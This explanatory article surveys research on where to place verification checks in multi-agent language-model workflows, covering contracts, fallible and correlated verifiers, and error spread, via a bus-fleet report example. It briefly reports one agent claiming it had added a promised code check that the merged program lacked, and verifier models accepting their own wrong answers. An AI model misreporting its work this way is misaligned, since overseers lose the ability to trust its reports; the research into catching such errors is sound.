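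A contract for the bus report might include these terms:

- The fleet has 60 buses.
- Distances are in kilometres and prices are in 2026 dollars.
- A winter day has a temperature of −10 °C.
- The price of the chargers belongs on the charging page only.
- Every page ends with a table of its figures and their sources.

The verifier of the charging page can now reject a plan for 80 buses without reading the cost page. To find conflicts over these points, verifiers compare each of the five pages with one contract instead of comparing ten pairs of pages. Twenty pages would need 20 comparisons instead of 190.

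*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check such contracts before any agent starts work. Each step of a workflow is described in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. A step has *preconditions*, which must be true before it starts, and *postconditions*, which it should make true. A program then checks whether earlier steps establish everything each later step needs.

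One of their examples has four parallel branches that each produce a list of research papers, and a later step that should merge the lists, remove duplicates and select candidates. The designer forgot the step that gathers the four results and makes them available outside the branches, so the merging step couldn't read the lists even if all four were perfect. A check of each branch would find nothing wrong, and an end check would reveal the problem only after all four agents had run. The program finds the error from the workflow's structure, without running any agent.

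In another test, the program rejected 21 of 40 workflows designed to answer questions about research papers. When Wang and colleagues removed the conditions that apply to the workflow as a whole, it rejected only 8. The other 13 had defects that the conditions on individual steps did not reveal. Some rejected workflows, for example, judged the options of a multiple-choice question one after another, so earlier judgements could influence later ones.

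Workflows that passed also performed better. On each of two sets of tasks, Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed with three that failed, using five models. On difficult software tasks, the average success rate was 58% for workflows that passed and 43% for those that failed. On questions about research papers, the rates were 37% and 28%.

The workflows that passed may also have been better in other ways, so repairing a specific defect is a stronger test. One workflow judged each answer option but didn't send the reasons to the step that chose the final answer. Adding the reasons raised its accuracy from 22% to 43%. This result comes from a single workflow with one model, but it shows how much a faulty handoff can lower accuracy even when the steps stay the same.

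An agreement is of little use unless somebody checks that the agents keep it. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% of the failures to broken or unverifiable commitments. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner could not have noticed, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. An orchestrator with access to both copies could have caught the omission before the merge by searching for the promised lines. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange verifiable details, such as the exact name and inputs of a function.

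### Errors that a contract cannot cover

A contract cannot guarantee that a page's content is true. The writer of the range page may use kilometres, assume −10 °C and cite a source, yet still copy the wrong figure. Before a run, Wang and colleagues' program assumes that every agent does its step correctly if the preconditions are met. It can check whether the agents did so only after the run.

Some conditions are also too imprecise for a program to test. In the workflows Wang and colleagues examined, a language model had to judge 158 of the 1,460 conditions. A language model had also written the conditions, and a manual review found 36 were wrong, usually because they were too lenient. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed.

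Other problems emerge only during the work. The range subagent might discover that buses in cold cities often have diesel heaters, which add to running costs and emissions. No one knew to mention heaters in the contract, so the cost page can comply with every term and still omit them. The contract can also assign the grid connection to the charging page only if the orchestrator thinks of it. Two pages may even follow the same contract and reach opposite conclusions, such as on whether frequent fast charging damages the batteries. Finding these gaps and contradictions requires a joint check or an end check.

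A contract also can't prevent the writer from dropping a caveat or confusing two figures. It can require every number in the report to match a table on one of the pages. A program can test this after the merge, but a sentence can repeat a number correctly and still misrepresent what it means.

The contract may also be wrong. If it gives the fleet as 60 buses and the city has 90, all five pages will agree with one another and with the contract. Without the contract, one subagent might have looked up the true number, and the contradiction between pages would have exposed the error. Somebody should check the contract against the council's original request and records before the branches start.

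## How do shared errors and unreliable verifiers change the choice?

The cost model for the bus report assumed that every check is perfect and that pages go wrong independently. Real verifiers miss some errors and reject some good work, and agents that rely on the same model or source often make the same mistake. With fallible checks, every policy lets some wrong reports reach the council, and the choice of where to check affects how many.

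### Checks that make mistakes

Suppose, as before, that each of five pages has a 10% chance of being wrong. Every check now has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The orchestrator replaces whatever a check rejects, and the replacement is as likely to be wrong as the original. To isolate the effect of the checks, suppose the writer makes no errors.

Out of 1,000 pages, 100 are wrong and the verifier accepts 20 of them. Of the 900 correct pages, it accepts 855. Among the 875 accepted pages, 2.3% are therefore wrong. With p for the error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, this share is

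p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same result as odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 4.75 here. A page that starts with odds of 9 to 1 therefore has odds of about 43 to 1 after it passes.

The share of accepted reports that contain an error then follows for each policy:

- **No check.** As before, 41% of reports contain an error.
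- **Pre-merge checks.** All five accepted pages are right with probability (855/875)⁵ ≈ 0.89, so 11% of reports contain an error.
- **End check.** The verifier accepts a fifth of the faulty reports (0.41 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08) and 95% of the good ones (0.59 × 0.95 ≈ 0.56). Errors remain in 0.08/0.64 ≈ 13% of the reports it accepts.
- **Both.** Only 11% of reports are faulty when they reach the end check, and 2.5% of those it accepts contain an error.

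The next table adds the cost, using the earlier prices of 10 cents for a page, 2 for a page check, 5 for the merge and 4 for the end check. If the end check fails, the orchestrator must start again from scratch, even if the pages passed their own checks, because a fallible page check no longer proves that a page is right.

| Policy | Accepted reports with an error | Cost per accepted report |
|---|---|---|
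| No check | 41% | 55 |
| Pre-merge checks | 11% | 74 |
| End check | 13% | 92 |
| Both | 2.5% | 89 |

An end check alone is never the best choice here, because adding page checks lowers both the cost and the share of wrong reports. The best of the other policies depends on how much harm a wrong report does. Checking nothing is best if the harm is below about 62 cents, pre-merge page checks alone are best from there to about 188 cents, and using both kinds of check is best above that. An end check that could trace faults would do better than the one in this table.

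### The price of false alarms

Even when all five branches are correct, at least one page check raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of runs. Each false alarm means redoing and rechecking only one page. When the end check works alone, it rejects about 36% of reports, and 92% of those are faulty. Each rejection means redoing a whole round. Once page checks have removed most errors, the end check rejects 13% of reports, and about a third of those are good.

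False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If only 1% of pages are wrong, 86% of the pages that a verifier rejects are correct. At that error rate, page checks before the merge and a single check at the end each leave errors in about 1.1% of reports, but the page checks cost 69 per accepted report and the end check costs 65.

### Why one detection rate is not enough

The small difference between 11% and 13% depends on the doubtful assumption that every check has the same detection rate. When a report has two wrong pages, its verifier has two chances to notice an error. If the end check had an 80% chance of noticing each wrong page separately, it would leave errors in 11% of accepted reports, the same as the page checks.

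But an end check may also do worse, because the merge can hide errors. If the end check detects only half of the faulty reports, 27% of the reports it accepts contain an error. Adding page checks lowers this share to 6%. However, a page check cannot detect contradictions between pages, which this calculation leaves out.

The detection rate also depends on which model made the error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking the steps of difficult mathematical solutions, compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as verifiers. All three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, more easily than errors by the two stronger models. An operator who upgrades the subagents may therefore get fewer errors but miss a larger share of them. If the page error rate falls from 10% to 5% and the detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the share of accepted pages that are wrong falls only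 from 2.3% to 2.2%.

### Shared errors when every part must be right

We have assumed so far that errors are independent, which is pessimistic for a report that needs all five pages to be correct. Suppose each page is still wrong 10% of the time, but either all the pages are wrong or none are. Then only 10% of reports are faulty, compared with 41% when the errors are independent. The council treats a report with one wrong page the same as a report with five, so fewer reports are faulty when the errors occur together.

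Aksu gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence. The chance that the whole is faulty is at least the error rate of the worst part and at most the sum of all the parts' rates, which is between 10% and 50% for the bus report. In a case between total dependence and independence, where all five pages fail together in 5% of runs and independent errors make up the rest of each page's 10% error rate, 27% of reports are faulty.

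Shared errors change where checks are most useful. In the earlier case with perfect verifiers and a merge that goes wrong 5% of the time, page errors were independent, and a good report cost 105 with an end check alone and 76 with pre-merge checks as well. If all the pages fail together, the cost with an end check alone drops to 69, because fewer rounds fail and a failed round no longer throws away good pages. The cost with both checks stays at 76. The end check alone costs less once fewer than about 18% of rounds have a wrong page.

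This favorable result depends on two assumptions. The first is that each page's error rate stays at 10%. If a shared cause adds new errors, more reports will be faulty. For example, if the orchestrator names the wrong city in 5% of runs, on top of the pages' independent errors, the share of faulty reports rises from 41% to 44%. The second assumption is that a retry removes the shared cause. Five fresh subagents with the same wrong instructions will write about the same wrong city, and the orchestrator will keep ordering new rounds until somebody corrects the instructions.

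### Shared errors in a vote

When branches give rival answers to one question, dependence has the opposite effect, because shared mistakes can put a wrong answer in the majority.

Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the size of this effect for nine agents that vote yes or no. If each agent is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 1.96% of cases. The paper then adds a shared failure, such as a misleading document that all nine agents retrieve, which occurs in 10% of cases and raises each agent's error rate to 80%. The majority is now wrong in 11.57% of cases. Nearly all of the increase comes from cases with the shared failure, in which the majority is wrong 98% of the time.

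Nine required parts behave very differently. With independent errors of 20%, at least one of the nine is wrong 87% of the time, against 1.96% for a majority vote among nine agents with the same error rate. Shared failure raises the average error rate to 26%, so a fair test of dependence compares it with independent errors at that same rate:

| Nine branches, each wrong 26% of the time on average | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
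|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is wrong | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| At least one required part is wrong | 93% | 88% |

Merging votes in several stages can also lose information. In one of Krishnamaneni's arrangements, three group leaders each collect three votes. If each leader passes on only the group's majority, the final error is 12.42%, compared with 11.57% for a single vote of all nine agents. Suppose two groups each have two yes votes and the third has none. Two of the three leaders report yes, so the final result is yes even though only four of the nine agents voted yes. If the leaders pass on the number of yes votes instead, the result is exactly the same as in a single vote.

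### Which votes to check

A natural way to reduce verification is to check only close votes. Krishnamaneni compared checking votes of five to four or six to three with checking cases at random and with ranking cases by how much a check should reduce the error. All three methods checked the same expected share of cases, and each check replaced the majority's answer with that of a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time.

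| Agent error during a shared failure | Cases checked | Close votes first | Random | Ranked by expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes works as well as the ranking in the first row, but worse than choosing at random in the second. When each agent is wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, only about 5% of these failures produce a close vote, so checking close votes misses almost all of them. Another 39% produce a unanimous wrong answer. As a result, 24% of unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 10% in the milder case, and the ranking checks unanimous votes first.

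To use the ranking, an operator must know how often the majority and the verifier are wrong at each vote margin. Estimating those rates requires a sample of cases with trusted answers. The sample must include unanimous votes, which an operator who checks only close votes would never collect. The model also assumes that all checks cost the same and that all agents are equally skilled.

### How often models make the same mistake

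Measurements of real models suggest that shared mistakes are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

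Similar studies of judge models translate the correlation into a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry as much statistical information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

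Some of those errors may be debatable, because the label counted as correct was the majority opinion of 100 people, who disagreed on many of the questions. But differences in difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave judges pairs of responses and asked which was better. Their three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one test set, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of judges to validate product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

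| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, several families | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

More effective votes do not guarantee a better verdict. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. Adding five open judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. An average correlation can also be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers to concentrate errors where a group of judges shared a weakness. The correlation between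 votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would suggest a more independent panel, but the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

All these studies gave every model the same question, so their results apply to votes and panels of verifiers. They provide little evidence about five subagents that each answer a different question. If several pages of the bus report have errors at the same time, a shared source or instruction is a more likely cause than the subagents running on the same model.

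### Verifiers that share the agent's mistakes

The most damaging dependence for a pre-merge check is between a subagent and its verifier, because a verifier is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had chosen them itself, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company.

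In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy improved when a verifier filtered the answers. The gain was largest when solver and verifier came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. It also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. More capable models tended to be more lenient towards wrong answers from their own family, although they were better at checking others. The gain from self-checking may be small partly because some recent models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds less.

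*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how readily models accept their own wrong answers and those of other models. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged whether answers were correct without being told the source. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. When all six judged the same wrong answers, each model's odds of accepting an answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own, after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

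These are weak verifiers on a hard task. If page verifiers accepted 71% of wrong pages and had a 5% false-alarm rate, 33% of bus reports would still contain an error, compared with 41% without checks.

Hiding the answer from the verifier did not solve the problem. When models that had been wrong solved the question again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower test. They identified one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, had the model examine only that detail, and used the result to decide between them. This caught 24% of the wrong acceptances but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. For the range page, the equivalent would be to ask what temperature the source gives for its range figure, instead of asking whether the page is right.

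Software tests can inherit mistakes in the same way. Konstantinou (2026) found in *On the risk of coding before testing* that when a model writes tests after writing faulty code, the tests often repeat the fault and detect significantly fewer errors than independently written tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models shown faulty code wrote more tests that confirmed the faulty behaviour. Only about 3% of their tests exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the corrected version. An orchestrator can avoid some of this by having the verifier write tests from the interface contract before it sees any code.

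### Two checks with the same blind spots

The 2.5% figure for pre-merge and end checks together holds only if the end check is just as likely to catch an error after a page check has missed it. That is unlikely when the same model does both checks, because the errors that survive the first check are the ones that model tends to miss.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how quickly this weakens a series of checks. In the theory, each error has a fixed probability of getting past every check, and that probability is higher for errors that are hard to see. In the following example, half of the answers are wrong at the start, and each check misses 30% of errors on average and raises no false alarms. In the last column, the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3.

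| Checks passed | Wrong answers if misses are independent | Wrong answers if misses are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The same correlation would roughly double the share of wrong bus reports after both checks. A verifier that misses 20% of errors on average would miss 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 44% of the errors that a similar verifier had already missed, so 5.4% of accepted reports would contain an error instead of 2.5%. If both verifiers missed exactly the same errors, the share would be about 11%, and the end check would add cost and false alarms without catching any more errors.

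Repeating a check doesn't help with errors that the type of verifier can never detect. If 10% of wrong pages have such errors, more checks by similar verifiers can't bring the share of accepted pages that are wrong below about 1.1%, or the share of reports that are wrong below 5.4%. Verifiers can also keep rejecting the same correct answers. Han shows that further checks can then eventually remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. The remedy is a different kind of check, such as a model from another family, a program or a new source of evidence. For the bus report, the page verifiers could open the sources while a program compares the report's figures with the tables on the pages.

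### When a shared tool fails

Agents and verifiers can also fail together because they depend on the same tool. In an extreme case of Krishnamaneni's voting model, the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure. Checking every case then gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without any checks. Checking only five-to-four votes lowers the error to 10.39%.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) studies how to choose between checks when a tool's condition is hidden. One check runs a test program and uses few resources, but it catches far fewer errors when the tool is degraded. Other checks use more resources but do not depend on the tool. The controller receives only a noisy warning signal, which it uses to update the probability that the tool has degraded.

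The basic rule is to move up from one check to a better one if

extra cost ≤ λ(1 − g)μ × (increase in detection rate)

Here λ is the cost of a wrong output, μ is the probability that the input is wrong, and g is the probability that the agent makes a new error in the current step. The factor 1 − g appears because catching an inherited error helps only if the agent doesn't then make a new one. When g is zero and the alternative is no check, this becomes Deming's break-even rule with a detection rate added, and checking is worthwhile if μ exceeds the cost of the check divided by the product of λ and the check's detection rate.

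In one of their examples, λ is 10, g is 0.08 and μ is 0.35, so a perfect check would be worth 3.22. A check that costs 0.35 is worth using if it catches at least 11% of inherited errors, while a robust check that costs 1.50 must catch at least 47%. The best policy uses the cheaper check until the probability that the tool is degraded reaches about 35%, and then switches to the robust one. At the same average cost, this policy left 13.7% of outputs wrong, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks. The advantage disappeared when the warning signal carried no information, or when the same check was best whether or not the tool was degraded.

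These results come from simulated data with costs and detection rates that Anand and Singh chose, so they show how the rule works but not how much it would save in practice. The model also doesn't represent an assembly merge, because each output inherits errors from only one input. When Anand and Singh made groups of eight agents sometimes fail together, while keeping each agent's rate of new errors at 10%, the average share of wrong outputs stayed at about 17%. Shared errors would matter much more in a merge that needed all eight outputs. Counting only new errors, at least one output would be wrong 57% of the time if the agents failed independently, but 38% of the time if all eight failed together in 5% of runs.

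## What have experiments with agent workflows found about where to check?

In experiments with agent workflows, errors in the final step did the most damage, and checking every subtask often raised accuracy considerably. The main studies do not show whether a fixed budget for checks does more good before or after a merge.

### Where a fault does the most damage

Ro and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, tested which steps in a workflow matter most. They ran a workflow normally, then introduced a fault at one node and reran everything downstream. They define a node's *vulnerability* as the average loss of accuracy in the final result over many such faults.

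They used three kinds of fault, each of which could occur in the bus report:

- **A changed instruction** (29% of faults) imitates an agent that misunderstands its task. The range subagent looks for the summer range.
- **Missing context** (19%) imitates information lost between agents. The writer receives four pages instead of five.
- **A wrong output** (53%) imitates faulty reasoning or a failed program. The range page gives 280 km where the source gives 180.

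The proportions come from Cemri and colleagues' failure taxonomy, leaving out the types that concern verification or workflow control, such as repeated steps. An automatic planner generated more than 100 task graphs for reasoning, mathematics and programming problems, and the tests produced over 15,000 run records. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero so that chance variation would not be mistaken for damage.

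Final nodes were the most vulnerable, followed by initial nodes. Faults in intermediate nodes did the least harm because later steps often corrected them. Vulnerability rose strongly with fan-in but had little or no relation to *fan-out*, the number of nodes that receive a node's output.

The result for final nodes is partly due to the method. More than half of the faults replaced a node's output. The final node's output is the answer, so no later step can correct it. In many task graphs, the final node also has the highest fan-in, so the effects of position and fan-in may overlap.

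The finding about intermediate nodes is less predictable, and it differs from the cost model for the bus report, in which any wrong page spoils the result. Later steps can probably repair errors more often when the branches overlap more. For example, the writer may notice a disagreement if two pages mention the winter range, but has nothing to compare if only one does.

### A rule for placing a few checks

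From these results, Ro and colleagues derived a rule for a workflow that can afford k checks:

1. Check the final node.
2. Check the initial node.
3. Check the remaining nodes in order of fan-in, starting with the highest, until the budget runs out.

For the bus report, the first check goes to the finished text. The second depends on what counts as the initial node. If it is the orchestrator's division of the task, the second check goes to those instructions and the five pages come last. If the graph starts with the subagents, all five pages are initial nodes and come second. The rule assumes a single initial node, so it doesn't determine which page to check first.

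If the orchestrator is treated as the initial node in the two-chapter report, a budget of four checks covers the finished report, the orchestrator's instructions and both chapters. The cheapest plan in the cost calculation also checked the chapters and the report, but that calculation left out errors by the orchestrator. It includes chapter checks because each covers three pages, while the rule includes them because faults in nodes with many inputs did more damage.

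Ro and colleagues compared their rule with random placement and even spacing, choosing verifiers the same way each time. At equal budgets, their rule consistently gave higher accuracy. Their complete system, Sherlock, was on average 18.3% more accurate than the same workflows without checks.

Only part of that gain comes from placement, because Sherlock also learns which verifier to use for each subtask by weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the cost. The agents doing the work used a small model with 8 billion parameters, while one of the verifiers used a model with 70 billion, so some of the improvement may come from bringing a stronger model into the workflow. The gain could be much smaller in a workflow built on a leading model, because stronger agents make fewer mistakes for a verifier to find.

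### Expensive checks and harmful ones

Verifiers can use far more resources than the work they check. Ro and colleagues found that checking a single output increased the cost by up to 53 times. In the bus example, a page costs 10 cents and a check costs 2 cents. If the check instead cost 53 times as much as the page, it would cost more than $5, while an entire good report costs about $1 even when the orchestrator starts again after every failure. The work saved would not justify such a check at any plausible error rate, but preventing a very harmful error might.

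More expensive checks did not always improve accuracy more, and some reduced it. One method collected several answers to the same question and used a judge model to find the majority view. When the judge selected an existing answer, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 76.2% on one set of programming tasks and from 65.8% to 71.4% on tasks that required tools. When the same judge wrote a new answer based on the majority, accuracy on the tool tasks fell to 39.7%. Ro and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's specialised training, which made it more likely to ignore the required format.

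An operator can reduce this risk by letting the verifier accept or reject a page but not rewrite it. A false alarm then wastes a retry, but the verifier cannot add errors to the page.

### Why vulnerability is not the value of a check

A fault-injection test measures how much harm an error does once it exists. The value of a check also depends on how often errors occur there and how many of them the verifier catches. For a check that looks only for new errors at one node, the share of wrong results it prevents is roughly

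q × s × d

where q is the probability of a new error, s is the probability that the error spoils the final result, and d is the detection rate. This assumes that the orchestrator repairs whatever the check finds.

Suppose 10% of pages are wrong, and a wrong page spoils the bus report 60% of the time. The writer makes an error in 5% of reports, and 95% of those errors spoil the report. If every check catches every error, checking one page saves 6% of reports from being wrong, while checking the writer's work saves 4.75%. Checking the page helps more because page errors are more common, even though each one is less likely to spoil the report.

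An end check can also catch errors that came from the pages, which this comparison doesn't measure because it injects a fault into the writer's step. If all the errors are independent, about 30% of reports are wrong without checks, and a perfect end check could catch all of them. Checking all five pages would prevent about 25%, because the writer's errors would remain.

But a merge can hide the evidence of an error, so the end check may be much less likely to catch errors from the pages. Fault injection alone can't show whether the end check's wider coverage outweighs the weaker evidence. To find out, an experimenter would have to give one verifier a wrong page and another the finished report built from it, then compare how often each notices the error.

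### How an error spreads between agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, traced one false statement as it passed between agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source's move. At each step, they measured the share of agents that repeated or relied on the notice. Agents that explicitly rejected it did not count toward this share.

The pattern depended on how the agents exchanged messages:

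- In a *chain*, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time.
- In a *star*, where a central agent communicates with all the others, the error jumped to the other agents once the central one had accepted it.
- In a *mesh*, where agents broadcast to one another, nearly all of them had adopted the error within three steps.

The researchers tested two software frameworks of each shape. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error. Some of these workflows included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, so assigning a reviewer did not reliably stop the error, probably because a plausible notice contains no sign that it is out of date. A reviewer would have to look up the current data source, just as the verifier of the range page has to open its source.

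In the two star frameworks, Xie and colleagues also compared errors that began with the central agent with errors that began with one of the others:

| Framework | Agents affected, error starts at the centre | Agents affected, error starts at an outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

An outer agent's error could reach the others only through the central agent, which usually didn't pass it on. The orchestrator is the central agent in the bus workflow, so this is another reason to check its instructions before the subagents start.

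This does not necessarily contradict the finding that fan-out hardly matters, even though the central agent of a star has the highest fan-out. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that adopted an error, while Ro and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer. An error that reaches more agents may not make the final answer less accurate, because one affected page can spoil a report just as five can. The agents in a star or mesh may also exchange several rounds of messages, while a task graph has no loops.

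The spread model that Xie and colleagues used offers one explanation for the effect of fan-in. Suppose k of an agent's inputs contain the same error, and each has an independent chance β of convincing the agent. The agent then adopts the error with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

If β is 30%, one wrong input misleads the agent 30% of the time, three mislead it 66% of the time, and five 83%. In the bus report, this increase matters mainly for errors with a common cause, such as a wrong fleet size that appears on several pages. The writer may take the repetition as confirmation, and a verifier who only compares the pages with one another would make the same mistake.

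### What happens when every subtask has a check

Checking what every agent produces can stop many of these errors. Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends back any message that contradicts those. It kept errors out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that instead tests each subtask's output against criteria specific to that subtask. A planning agent divides a task into subtasks and writes the checks for each one before any work begins.

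The system works as follows:

1. The planner draws a task graph and specifies the name and format of every output.
2. For each subtask, it writes tests in the programming language Python, questions for a language-model verifier, or both.
3. An agent does the subtask without seeing the overall task.
4. The output has to pass every check. If it fails, the agent receives the reason and tries again, up to a limit of three attempts by default.
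5. If the subtask still fails, the planner draws a new plan based on the record of the failure, and the work starts again. The default limit is five rounds.

The checks therefore serve as an interface contract. The planner writes them before the subagents start, so they can't contain a subagent's mistake, but they can contain errors from the planner's own misunderstanding of the task.

Xu and colleagues compared the system with a workflow without checks and with one whose verifier simply asked whether each output followed its instructions. All three used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks. The table also shows the accuracy of each model working alone:

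| Test set | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4.1 alone | Workflow, no checks | Workflow, general verifier | Workflow, planned checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 61.2% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programs | 81.1% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Difficult programs | 27.0% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 90.0% | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
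| Olympiad mathematics | 25.0% | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Planned checks gave the best result on every test set, but part of their benefit came from recovering accuracy lost by dividing the work. On school mathematics, the small model alone was right 90% of the time. Splitting the problems without checks lowered this to 57%, and adding planned checks raised it to 94%, less than four percentage points above the small model alone. On olympiad problems, splitting with planned checks scored 16 points higher than the small model alone and roughly matched GPT-4.1 working alone.

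### Why the planned checks helped

One olympiad problem shows how a planned check can work better than a general one. It asks whether there is a number x for which the following equation has no solution for a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2. Both workflows first concluded that the equation had no solution at either value. But at *x* = −2 the numerator is also zero, so the equation is true for every *a*, and only *x* = 2 is a correct answer. The general verifier accepted −2 because it didn't compare the answer with the full expression. The planned workflow passed information from the first step to a later one, where a Python test exposed the mistake and the agent corrected its answer.

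On difficult programs, the general verifier accepted every wrong result (71.6% of tasks), so accuracy was the same as without checks. Planned checks accepted wrong results in 23.0% of tasks, but they also rejected correct results in 21.6%, which was about half of the 40.5% of tasks with correct results.

In Olympiad mathematics, by contrast, the workflow ended with a wrong answer in 58.8% of tasks, and in nearly all of those (55.4% of all tasks) the answer had passed its checks. More retries would hardly help with those errors, because the workflow retries only when a check fails, but better tests or a different kind of verifier might.

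When another comparison limited the system to its first plan, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 31.1% on difficult programs and from 41.2% to 32.0% on olympiad problems. Much of the gain therefore came from using failed checks to redesign the workflow, not just to repair single outputs. In the bus report, if the charging page keeps failing its check, the orchestrator might need to ask about the grid connection separately.

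The results also depend on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, accuracy on the news questions was 74.2% without checks, 64.6% with planned checks, and 79.0% with the general verifier. The same model working alone reached 84.4%. Most checks on these questions were instructions to a language model, because a Python test can rarely decide whether an article supports an answer.

Xu and colleagues describe the additional cost as modest, roughly a tenth of a cent per task. The agents that did the subtasks accounted for most of the spending, followed by the verifiers and then the planner. Planned checks made the planner more expensive, but they made verification cheaper on programming tasks, since running a Python test doesn't require calling a language model. This favours checking before a merge wherever a program can test a branch's output. Using a model to check a long page could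 cost quite a different amount.

### Results with and without an orchestrator

A central orchestrator can also check work before combining it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. It tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and test set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In the *independent* arrangement, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the *centralised* arrangement, an orchestrator assigns work, tracks progress and cross-checks the agents' reasoning before combining the results. In the *decentralised* arrangement, agents discuss the task with one another. The *hybrid* arrangement has both an orchestrator and discussion between agents.

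The study's most striking figures concern *error amplification*. It was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They estimate, from the records of the runs, how much extra work failures of coordination caused. The success rates show far smaller differences:

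| Arrangement | Error amplification | Success rate | Wrong results relative to one agent | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 |

The average success rates determine the relative numbers of wrong results, a ratio that Kim, Gu and colleagues themselves put at about 1.1 to 1.3. When they accounted for other features of coordination, error amplification had no significant direct effect on success (p = 0.66). The 17.2 figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much a check would save.

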